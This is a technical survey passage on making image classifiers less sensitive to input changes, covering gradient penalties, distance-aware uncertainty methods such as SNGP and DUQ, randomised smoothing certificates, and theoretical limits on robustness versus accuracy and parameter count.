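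Gradient, Jacobian and curvature penalties all require derivatives with respect to the input. Johnson and Rim's method penalises sensitivity in ReLU networks without these derivatives. ReLU turns a vector z into the average of z and |z|, and |z| is a reflection of z. The method carries the direction of each layer's reflection back through the weight matrices below it to get a direction in the input space, then penalises the network's response along these input directions.

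On MNIST, removing these directions from adversarial changes cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%. The resulting networks were as robust as those from 40-step adversarial training for changes up to 1.2% of the input's length, and training them took less computation than three-step training. They were less robust to larger changes, because the directions describe the network's behaviour only close to the image.

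### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

For years, gradient penalties seemed much weaker than adversarial training on large data sets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested one on a Swin transformer, an image classifier with smooth activation functions. They penalised the sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient, which is the dual norm when input changes are measured in the maximum norm. All networks started from the same ordinary pretrained network. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images classified correctly without an attack and under AutoAttack with three limits on the change to each pixel value.

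| Training | Seconds per batch | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 84.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient penalty | 1.85 | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 |
| Adversarial, three steps | 2.94 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |

The gradient penalty almost matches adversarial training for the smallest changes and trails it by 4.5 points at 4/255, as expected from a method based on a linear approximation. The adversarial training used changes of 4/255 throughout, so the gap at small sizes might be larger if it had also used smaller changes. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the gradient penalty reached 39.6% accuracy under attack and adversarial training reached 42.1%, but the penalised network was 8 points more accurate on unaltered images.

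How well the penalty worked depended heavily on the activation function. With the same penalty, a ResNet-50 with ReLU reached 6.8% accuracy under attack and 16.9% on unaltered images. Replacing ReLU with GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, raised these figures to 30.0% and 60.3%. Adversarial training worked about equally well with either function, reaching 31.6% and 32.6% under attack.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce a penalty on a ReLU network's input gradient, because that gradient changes in jumps. Adversarial training avoids the problem because it does not need to differentiate the input gradient. The earlier disappointing results may therefore be partly due to ReLU.

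They also checked the penalised transformer for gradient masking. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. The transformer kept 64% accuracy on adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% on examples made using its own gradients. If its gradients had been misleading, the other network's examples would probably have worked better. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the permitted input change grew.

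The gradient's structure matters as well as its size. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the transformer to have score gradients that followed the edges in the image, without penalising the gradients' size. This network reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 51.6% for the gradient penalty and zero for ordinary training.

The penalised and adversarially trained transformers had nearly the same average gradient length and curvature at unaltered images, but both rose faster along the direction of an attack in the penalised network. This probably explains much of its lower accuracy under attack. Starting from the adversarially trained network and penalising the gradient at adversarial examples instead gave 56.5% accuracy under attack, slightly more than adversarial training alone.

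A penalty at the training examples may also have less effect on new images. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* reports a large difference between gradient norms on the training and test sets. It suggests that away from the training data, networks may return to gradients like those they had before training.

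## Training networks to account for uncertainty

Many different functions fit the same training data, and they differ most where there are few examples. Ordinary training picks one of these functions, including any steep changes it has between examples. When the data do not determine where a steep change belongs, averaging over many networks or many noisy inputs can make changes in different places partly cancel. Another approach is to leave the function steep but report low confidence near the steep places, so that a user can reject the prediction. Storm and colleagues' finding that predictive uncertainty is higher where Lyapunov exponents are large suggests that this second approach is feasible.

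Averaging makes a network less sensitive to input changes, while low confidence only warns the user that a prediction may be wrong. A network can succeed at either without the other, and temperature scaling improves only the confidence estimates. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Ordinary networks are often overconfident, and temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all the scores by a constant T, chosen on held-out data. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that this divides the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same number, so the certified radius does not change.

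Imposing a Lipschitz bound during training affects both calibration and certified robustness. In one of Chiron and colleagues' experiments, a 1-Lipschitz network was underconfident, and its scores had to be multiplied by about 1.85 to correct this. Networks trained with a bound of about 32 needed no correction. Their method, LiST, computes the temperature T that best calibrates the network after each pass through the training data, then divides the bound by T. This tightens the bound whenever the network is overconfident. The final bound gives accurate probabilities, but the procedure does not ensure large certified radii. The loss therefore includes a separate margin term, which lets the user trade accuracy for robustness while the network stays calibrated.

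### Distance from the training data

An ordinary classifier makes confident predictions for any input far from its decision boundary, even if the input is unlike its training data. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) showed this with two interleaved crescents of points. An ensemble of ordinary networks was uncertain along the boundary and confident everywhere else, including far from the data.

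Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), replaces the last layer with a comparison between the input's features, which are the values in the last hidden layer, and a typical feature vector for each class, the centroid. The value for a class is

exp(−‖Wh − e‖² / (2ns²)),

where h is the feature vector, e the centroid, n its number of entries, W a learned matrix for that class and s a chosen length scale. This value is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance. The class with the highest value wins, and that value serves as the confidence. The values need not add up to 1, so an unfamiliar input can have a value near 0 for every class.

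The method fails if the network gives unfamiliar inputs features similar to those of training inputs, which van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse. In their example, each input consists of two numbers, both typically about 1 in size, and only the first affects the label. A network can ignore the second number, and then (1, 1000) has the same features as (1, 0), although it is very different from every training example. A doctor would want a warning if the second number were a medical measurement, but the network would be right to ignore it if it were the temperature on a distant planet. The labels alone don't determine which changes in the input should affect the features.

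To prevent feature collapse without making the features too sensitive, distance-aware methods aim for bounds on both sides:

a · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b · ‖x − x′‖, with a above 0.

The upper bound is the usual Lipschitz condition, which prevents a small change in the input from changing the features much. The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart. It is needed because a network that gives every input the same features would still satisfy the upper bound.

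DUQ encourages both with a penalty on the gradient of the summed class values. The penalty is the squared difference between the gradient's squared length and 1, so it grows when the gradient is too short or too long. On the crescents, penalising only long gradients gave much worse uncertainty estimates. But van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative, because the penalty controls the response in only one direction and the features could still collapse in every perpendicular direction.

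The penalty is also hard to train with. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality with a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and uses spectral normalisation instead. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces the penalty with a network whose design guarantees both bounds.

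### Two-sided bounds from residual blocks

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, found a simpler way to get both bounds. Their method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), applies spectral normalisation to the weights inside residual blocks, which compute x + g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant of α, its values at two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most αd, so the block's outputs are between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart. After m blocks, the distance is between (1 − α)ᵐ and (1 + α)ᵐ times the original.

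With ten blocks and α = 0.5, distances may shrink to 0.1% of their original size (0.5¹⁰) or grow to 58 times that size (1.5¹⁰). Two pairs of inputs that are equally far apart could then have feature distances that differ by a factor of 59,049. This is a very weak guarantee, since an input almost identical to a training example could have features farther from those of the training examples than an input quite unlike any of them. With α = 0.1, distances can shrink only to 35% of their original size or grow to 2.6 times that size, but each block can then hardly change its input, which restricts what the network can learn.

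Image classifiers usually lack even this guarantee, because the theorem requires as many features as inputs. A network that compresses the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into a few hundred features must give some different images the same features. Liu, Padhy and colleagues give a longer account of the method in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), where they call strict preservation of distance impossible in practice and probably undesirable. They choose the cap on the spectral norms based on performance on validation data, and a cap of 1 or more removes the lower bound.

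The case for spectral normalisation therefore rests on experiments. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) retuned eight kinds of neural network with it, and all eight preserved local distances better. The measure of preservation rose by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.01 for strong weight decay, so regularisation in general does not explain the effect.

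### From distance to confidence

SNGP's last layer is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which inputs with similar features have similar scores. The similarity of two feature vectors a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2). Suppose there is only one training example, with a known score of 4. For a new input at feature distance d, the score then has mean 4 · exp(−d²/2) and variance 1 − exp(−d²). SNGP can combine the two by dividing the mean m by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance, before converting it to a probability. With two classes, this gives:

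| Feature distance | Mean score | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.98 | 0.01 | 98% |
| 1 | 2.43 | 0.63 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.9999 | 51% |

Far from the data, the confidence approaches 50%, the value for a pure guess. An exact Gaussian process would have to compare all pairs of training examples, so SNGP approximates the similarity between examples with about a thousand random cosine functions of their features. It computes the variance from a matrix built during the last pass through the training data. Each prediction needs only one run of the network.

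Liu and colleagues tested the parts of SNGP separately on CIFAR-10. The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, such as blurred ones. The detection score measures how well the uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, and a perfect score is 1.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error, corrupted images | Detection of CIFAR-100 | Milliseconds per image |
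|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0 | 0.153 | 0.835 | 3.9 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0 | 0.178 | 0.859 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian process only | 95.9 | 0.175 | 0.887 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 95.9 | 0.090 | 0.905 | 6.3 |
| DUQ | 94.7 | 0.183 | 0.854 | 8.7 |
| Ensemble of ten | 96.6 | 0.087 | 0.888 | 38.1 |

Either part alone made calibration on corrupted images slightly worse, but together they cut calibration error by about 40%, almost matching an ensemble that takes six times as long.

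In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues argued that the features matter more than the output layer. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. It then fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and treats an input as unfamiliar if its features have low density under all of these distributions. When trained on CIFAR-10, DDU gave a picture of a street number higher uncertainty than a CIFAR-10 picture in 97.9% of random pairs, compared with 94.0% for SNGP, 93.7% for DUQ and 97.7% for an ensemble of five networks.

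DDU also separates uncertainty about ambiguous inputs, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, from uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, such as a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier. More training data, in this case pictures of shoes, would reduce only the second kind. Mukhoti and colleagues found that a network's class probabilities identified ambiguous digits well, but for pictures of clothing the probabilities could be concentrated on one digit or spread evenly. Feature density distinguished clothing from digits only when the network had well-behaved features. In VGG-16, which has no residual connections, the densities overlapped.

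### How well distance works as a warning

Later tests of distance-based methods have given mixed results. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) found that single-network methods detected unfamiliar data well but were poorly calibrated when inputs drifted gradually away from the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained SNGP on images of white blood cells and amyloid plaques, and found it less overconfident on other data sets than an ordinary network or one with dropout. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) counts SNGP among the strongest single-network methods, but notes that it does not capture uncertainty about which of several well-fitting solutions is right.

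Wizgall and colleagues generated the target values of 13 data sets from known random processes, so they could compare the uncertainty estimates with the correct uncertainty. A version of SNGP was one of the two best of 17 methods. Spectral normalisation improved all four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, but made no difference to ensembles or dropout, which measure disagreement between predictions.

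Uncertainty based on distance from the training data can miss a new kind of input, as a test by Wizgall and colleagues shows. After training on white wines, SNGP gave the red wine higher uncertainty in 97.6% of random pairs of a red and a white wine. When they compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, the share fell to 54.7%, barely above chance, while an ensemble reached 66.6%. A classifier trained on both kinds could still tell these wines apart easily, reaching 95.4%.

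Adversarial examples pose the same problem in a more extreme form, because they are designed to be close to ordinary images. If the features preserve distances well, an adversarial example has nearly the same features as the original image, which gives a distance-based method no basis for lowering its confidence. If they preserve distances poorly, an attacker may be able to move the features into the middle of another class, where confidence is high. Distance awareness is therefore suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, and any protection against attacks has to come from the upper bound on how far the features can move when the input changes.

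### Teaching confidence to fall along attack directions

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele proposed in 2020, lowers confidence on adversarial examples directly. Ordinary adversarial training requires the correct label at every altered input within a distance ε. Stutz and colleagues instead search for the change δ that gives a wrong class the highest confidence, then train the network to be less certain the larger that change is. The target puts a weight of λ on the correct label and spreads the rest evenly over all classes, where

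λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)^ρ.

With ten classes and ρ = 10, an input change of one tenth of ε gives λ = 0.35 and a target probability of 0.41 for the correct class. At half of ε, the target is 0.101, almost the same as for each of the other nine classes. In use, the network rejects any input for which its confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set this threshold so that the network still accepted 99% of the unaltered images it classified correctly.

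Predictions spread evenly across the classes are easier to extend beyond ε than confident ones, because they do not depend on which class is nearby. Stutz and colleagues trained networks only on changes limited in the maximum norm, yet the networks also became more robust to larger changes and to changes limited in other norms. The networks were also more accurate on unaltered images than those from ordinary adversarial training. Testing them fairly required new attacks that maximise confidence in a wrong class, because an attack that stops just past the decision boundary produces an input that the network rejects.

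This training makes the probabilities change more sharply around the data. If ε is 0.03 per pixel, the target confidence drops from 1 to 0.41 within a change of 0.003 per pixel, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. An attacker who cannot make the network accept a wrong answer may still be able to make it reject a valid image. That may be acceptable if a person can review rejected images, but less so if a car has to decide immediately whether to brake.

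### Averaging over weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, which describes how plausible each setting is given the data. It averages the scores from many settings drawn from this distribution. An ensemble averages the scores of a few networks trained separately from different starting weights. The gradient of the average score is the average of the individual gradients in both cases, so opposing parts cancel. If two networks have gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4), each has a sensitivity of 5, but their average has the gradient (3, 0) and a sensitivity of 3.

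Tholeti and Kalyani (2022), in *The robust way to stack and bag*, proved that the Lipschitz constant of a weighted average of networks is at most the weighted average of their constants. As the example shows, an ensemble can be less sensitive than any of its members when their gradients differ in direction, although Tholeti and Kalyani infer that it can at best match the least sensitive one. They ran a small test on MNIST with fairly weak attacks, and the results were mixed. Three fully connected networks kept 12.8%, 45.7% and 48.4% accuracy under a multi-step attack. Both ways of averaging them beat the best single network, with 50.3% for a plain average and 52.9% for one that gave more weight to the less sensitive networks. Three convolutional networks kept 28.8%, 79.5% and 87.4%, but their plain average kept 78.8% and their weighted average 86.5%, both below the best single network.

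In 2020 Ginevra Carbone and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect Bayesian networks to resist attacks. Natural images lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible images. The training data determine how the output changes along that surface but not off it, so networks that fit the data have different gradients in the directions off the surface. Carbone and colleagues proved that these gradients average to zero for infinitely wide networks with unlimited data, under suitable assumptions about the distribution of the weights. An attack that uses the averaged gradient then has no direction to follow. Their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST seemed to support this result.

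The output can still change steeply near data points where the gradient is zero, as the earlier cases of gradient masking showed. The theorem also needs the exact distribution over weights, which nobody can compute for a large network. In "Attacking Bayes" (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues tested Bayesian networks trained with several leading approximations and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method often used as the reference. Relatively simple attacks succeeded against all of them, and attacks also defeated systems that used Bayesian uncertainty to detect adversarial examples. Feng and colleagues traced earlier reports of robustness to conceptual and experimental errors. Their results do not disprove the theorem, but they remove most of the evidence that it describes networks people can train.

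Averaging the outputs of several networks removes only the sensitivity that differs between them. In the theorem of Vardi and colleagues, a single direction changes the answer of every network that gradient flow can reach, so an average of those networks would fail too. Ensembles still improve accuracy and calibration. Liu and colleagues recommend ensembles of SNGP networks because ordinary ensembles mainly add uncertainty near the decision boundary and can stay overconfident far from the data.

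### Averaging over noisy inputs

Randomised smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it, so it averages over inputs instead of weights. The noise in each entry is independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. Training on noisy images helps the underlying network recognise the copies and also acts as a mild penalty on derivatives. A proof guarantees that sufficiently small changes to the input cannot change the vote, however steep the underlying network is. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the tightest possible form of this guarantee in 2019.

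Let p(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x receives a given class. Moving x slightly in some direction has the same effect as shifting the noise in that direction. Let Z be the noise along this direction, measured in units of σ, and let g be 1 when the network chooses the class and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the normal density gives

slope of p = (1/σ) · (average of g · Z).

The average of g is p, whatever the network. For a fixed p, the average of g · Z is largest when the network chooses the class exactly for the highest values of Z, which happens when the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the movement. That largest value is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The function Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, and its own slope is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). By the chain rule the two φ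 terms cancel, so

slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) ≤ 1/σ.

After a probit transform, the smoothed probability of every class is thus Lipschitz with constant 1/σ over the whole input space. The lead of class A over class B can shrink from both sides, at a combined rate of at most 2/σ, which gives a certified radius of

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For σ = 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the transformed values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, more than 40 times this radius.

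The program estimates the probabilities from samples, because nobody can compute them exactly, and uses a cautious lower limit. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same class, p_A is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.75. If 100,000 copies agree, the limit rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 1.91, so a thousand times as much computation increases the radius only about two and a half times. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test set of 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. Brau and colleagues consider these drawbacks a serious obstacle to using the method in practice.

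Noise also hides detail that the network needs. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 classified 67% of ImageNet test images correctly with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. Even so, it certified 37% of images at a radius of 1, compared with the 22.4% that LipNeXt later reached with a built-in bound. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification and certified 71% of images at a radius of 0.5, where Cohen and colleagues had certified 49%.

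The share of votes for a class measures how stable the network's answer is under noise. It is not the probability that the answer is correct, so a smoothed classifier may need separate calibration.

### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An attacker can also corrupt a network's confidence without changing the predicted class. In 2021 Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv designed an attack that lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones. Accuracy stays the same because no label changes, but a user who rejects the least confident predictions discards correct answers and keeps mistakes. On ImageNet, very small input changes severely damaged the confidence estimates from ordinary class probabilities, ensembles and dropout.

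Limiting a network's sensitivity also limits how much a small input change can alter its confidence. In a 1-Lipschitz network with two classes, a change of length 0.1 moves the margin by at most 0.14 and the probability by at most 3.5 percentage points. With smoothing at σ = 0.5, the same change moves the transformed probability by at most 0.2, which keeps a class probability of 90% between 86% and 93%. SNGP's guarantee is much weaker. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, a change of 0.1 could move the features by up to 5.8. In the example with one training point, a feature distance of 3 was enough to reduce the confidence from 98% to 51%.

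## What low sensitivity costs in accuracy, parameters and data

Networks trained to resist attacks usually classify unaltered images less accurately than ordinary networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this drop in accuracy for 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary network of the same architecture, and Bunzel found published results for 90 such counterparts. The last column of the table covers those 90, and the other columns cover all 186.

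| Images and largest change allowed | Robust networks | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Loss against same architecture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

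Only one of the 90 robust networks was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, by 0.39 points. Some of the robust networks were trained on millions of extra images, so the loss in accuracy may be larger when both networks have the same data.

A similar pattern had appeared among networks not trained for robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and fitted a curve on which successful attacks are about two-thirds smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is inherent in recognising images or comes from current training methods.

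### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much data it learns from. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d inputs is ηy plus normal noise with variance 1, where η is small.

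With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one of these weak inputs predicts the label barely better than chance. But their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change every input by 0.06 moves the mean to −0.03y, so the sign is correct only 0.13% of the time. The first input has size 1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this input is 95% accurate with or without this attack.

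No classifier can combine the two advantages. The attack gives the weak inputs the same distribution they have in the opposite class, so an attacked example whose first input is right looks like an unaltered example of the other class whose first input is wrong. Such unaltered examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy gets at most a fifth of them wrong. Because the attacked examples look the same but belong to the opposite class, any answer that is wrong for the unaltered examples is right for the attacked ones. The classifier is therefore right on at most a fifth of these attacked examples, which are 95% of all attacked examples, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

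The conflict would disappear if the first input always matched the label, so whether the task resembles real image recognition depends on how much of the information in photographs survives small changes. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy with few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full data sets. We would expect this if networks with enough data learn to use weak patterns that robust networks have to ignore.

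### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes do not overlap in this way. They measured the maximum-norm distance from each training image to the nearest image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distance in each data set. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

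| Data set | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images.

Yang and colleagues then proved that separated classes allow a classifier to be accurate and locally smooth. Suppose any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. A classifier can score each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and choose the class with the lowest score. Moving the input changes its distance to a class by at most the distance moved, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.

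An input in class A scores 0 for A and at least 2 for every other class. Moving the input by less than r keeps the score for A below 1 and the others above 1, so the answer stays the same. If the smallest distance measured in CIFAR-10 held for all possible images, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual attack limit.

Most of the argument depends on that "if". As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem concerns every image that could occur, but their measurements cover only the images in the data sets. This difference is large in high dimensions. Examples from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would easily pass the same test, even though no accurate and robust classifier exists for that task. Among 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak inputs each, the closest pair with different labels would typically be about 4.4 apart in the maximum norm, more than 70 times the attack limit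 of 0.06, because two independent examples almost always differ a lot in at least one input.

Human vision is better evidence that an accurate classifier with low sensitivity exists for photographs, as Daniely and Schacham argued. But even proving that such a classifier exists would not show that a network can learn it from the available images. The classifier in the theorem uses the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of a dog, and a training set contains only a few thousand dog images.

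### Why a robust classifier can be hard to learn

Yang and colleagues found that robustness often failed to carry over to new images. Under a ten-step attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of the test images. Adding dropout to TRADES, which penalises differences between predictions for original and altered images, raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and barely changed accuracy on unaltered images. At least part of the loss of accuracy therefore comes from training methods that can be improved.

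Prach and Lampert (2024) proved in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that there can also be too little training data. Their construction for a training set of 50,000 examples has 23 inputs. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary table with about 4.2 million entries assigns a label to every combination. The last input is the label multiplied by a tiny number.

A classifier that uses the sign of the last input is always right and very easy to learn, but a tiny change can set that input to zero. A classifier that stores the whole table is also always right, and it withstands any change smaller than 1. But 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the table, and those entries give no information about the rest, so no learning method can exceed 50.6% robust accuracy averaged over all possible tables. Enough data would solve the problem, unlike in the task of Tsipras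 and colleagues, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same problem in CIFAR-10, whose photographs are far more regular than a random table. They split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The first 16 of the 3,072 components contain about 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them alone classified only 43% of test images correctly. Removing the first 512 components left only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reached 85%.

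They then combined the first 16 components with the last 2,560, leaving out those in between. An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on these images, while a network trained for robustness reached 35% certified accuracy. Much of the information that helps ordinary networks classify new images is therefore so faint that a small change can erase it. This makes robust learning harder, but a robust classifier that makes better use of the stronger patterns may still be possible.

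The limited capacity of robust architectures is also not the main obstacle at present. A 1-Lipschitz network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set with almost perfect certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. With one architecture, Prach and Lampert reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, depending on the loss function.

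*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studied inputs that networks classify confidently even though they are unlike the training data. The researchers started from random noise and changed it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with 90% confidence. For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real images of one class varied in about 20 or fewer. Across 18 networks, those whose resulting images varied in fewer dimensions were more robust, although even the most robust confidently assigned far too many images to a class.

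Part of this correlation may come from the method. A slight change to the starting noise is enough to make an ordinary network confident, so the final images are nearly the original noise, which varies in every dimension. The experiment still shows that the training images determine little about a network's outputs on inputs unlike them.

### The law of robustness

Smoothness may also require more parameters. Fitting n arbitrary labels generally takes about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly can take d times as many, where d is the number of inputs. If a network with p parameters fits the training labels more closely than their noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

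√(nd/p).

The noise level σ² is the mean squared error that remains even for the best possible predictor, because the labels are partly random. A network with a training error of σ² − ε has memorised some of that randomness. The full bound also contains the factor ε/σ and logarithmic terms. It rests on three assumptions:

- The weights have a limited size, and a small change to them changes the function only a little.
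- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a fixed Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them when d is large. Points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels contain some noise.

The idea of the proof is to bound the probability that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the function takes at least one of these two values with probability at most about exp(−d/L²) on a random input. Roughly half of the n examples have that value as their label, so the probability that the function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

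If a network can represent N functions, the chance that at least one fits the data is at most N · exp(−nd/L²). Rounding its p bounded weights to a fine grid makes N finite, with log N about p, up to logarithmic factors. A good fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging this condition gives the law, L ≳ √(nd/p).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 inputs each, so nd is about 154 million. With ten million parameters, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of at least √15.4, or about 3.9. With 154 million parameters, it gives at least 1. Both figures leave out unknown constants. The required number of parameters can't be raised much, because a function can fit the labels smoothly by storing every training point and placing a smooth bump of the right sign on it. Storing the points and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, again about 154 million. This function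 would be useless for new images far from all the bumps.

### What the law implies for real networks

The theorem scales inputs to a length of about 1, whereas a CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 has a length of about 28. In pixel units, the constant of 3.9 becomes 0.14. A network with outputs of +1 and −1 can withstand changes of length 36/255 even with a slope of 7.1, or about 200 in the theorem's units. Taken at face value, the law then requires only about 4,000 parameters, fewer than the 50,000 needed to fit arbitrary labels. The law therefore concerns robustness over distances comparable to those between images, and does not explain poor results at the small radii used in the usual benchmarks.

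In a different comparison, which they called highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke replaced the number of pixels with an effective dimension, the number of ways in which real images vary. For MNIST they took a value between 15 and 150, which puts nd between one and ten million. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and kept rising up to about three million. For ImageNet, similar reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion.

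The law also assumes noisy labels, but labels in standard image collections are mostly correct, and without noise a small network might represent a smooth and perfect classifier. The law doesn't apply if training stops when the error reaches the noise level. It also applies only to the largest slope, since a function can fit noisy labels while its average squared slope is exponentially small.

Later work has changed some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that nd parameters may not be necessary for general input distributions, and its bounds apply to norms other than the Euclidean one. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes one bound for general bounded data as growing like n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the bound hardly constrains a network. The paper also reports an extension from squared error to common classification losses.

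The limit on weight size is harder to remove because, as Bubeck and Sellke point out, a single unlimited number could encode a whole list of functions, which would make the parameter count meaningless. For deep networks, their basic bound also falls with the square root of depth, but this advantage nearly disappears if the product of layer norms stays moderate.

### What more data and computation have achieved

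Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improves with scale. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images and fitted formulas such as

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink with scale, while E remains however large the network and the data set become. The best use of extra computation was to increase N and D at about the same rate.

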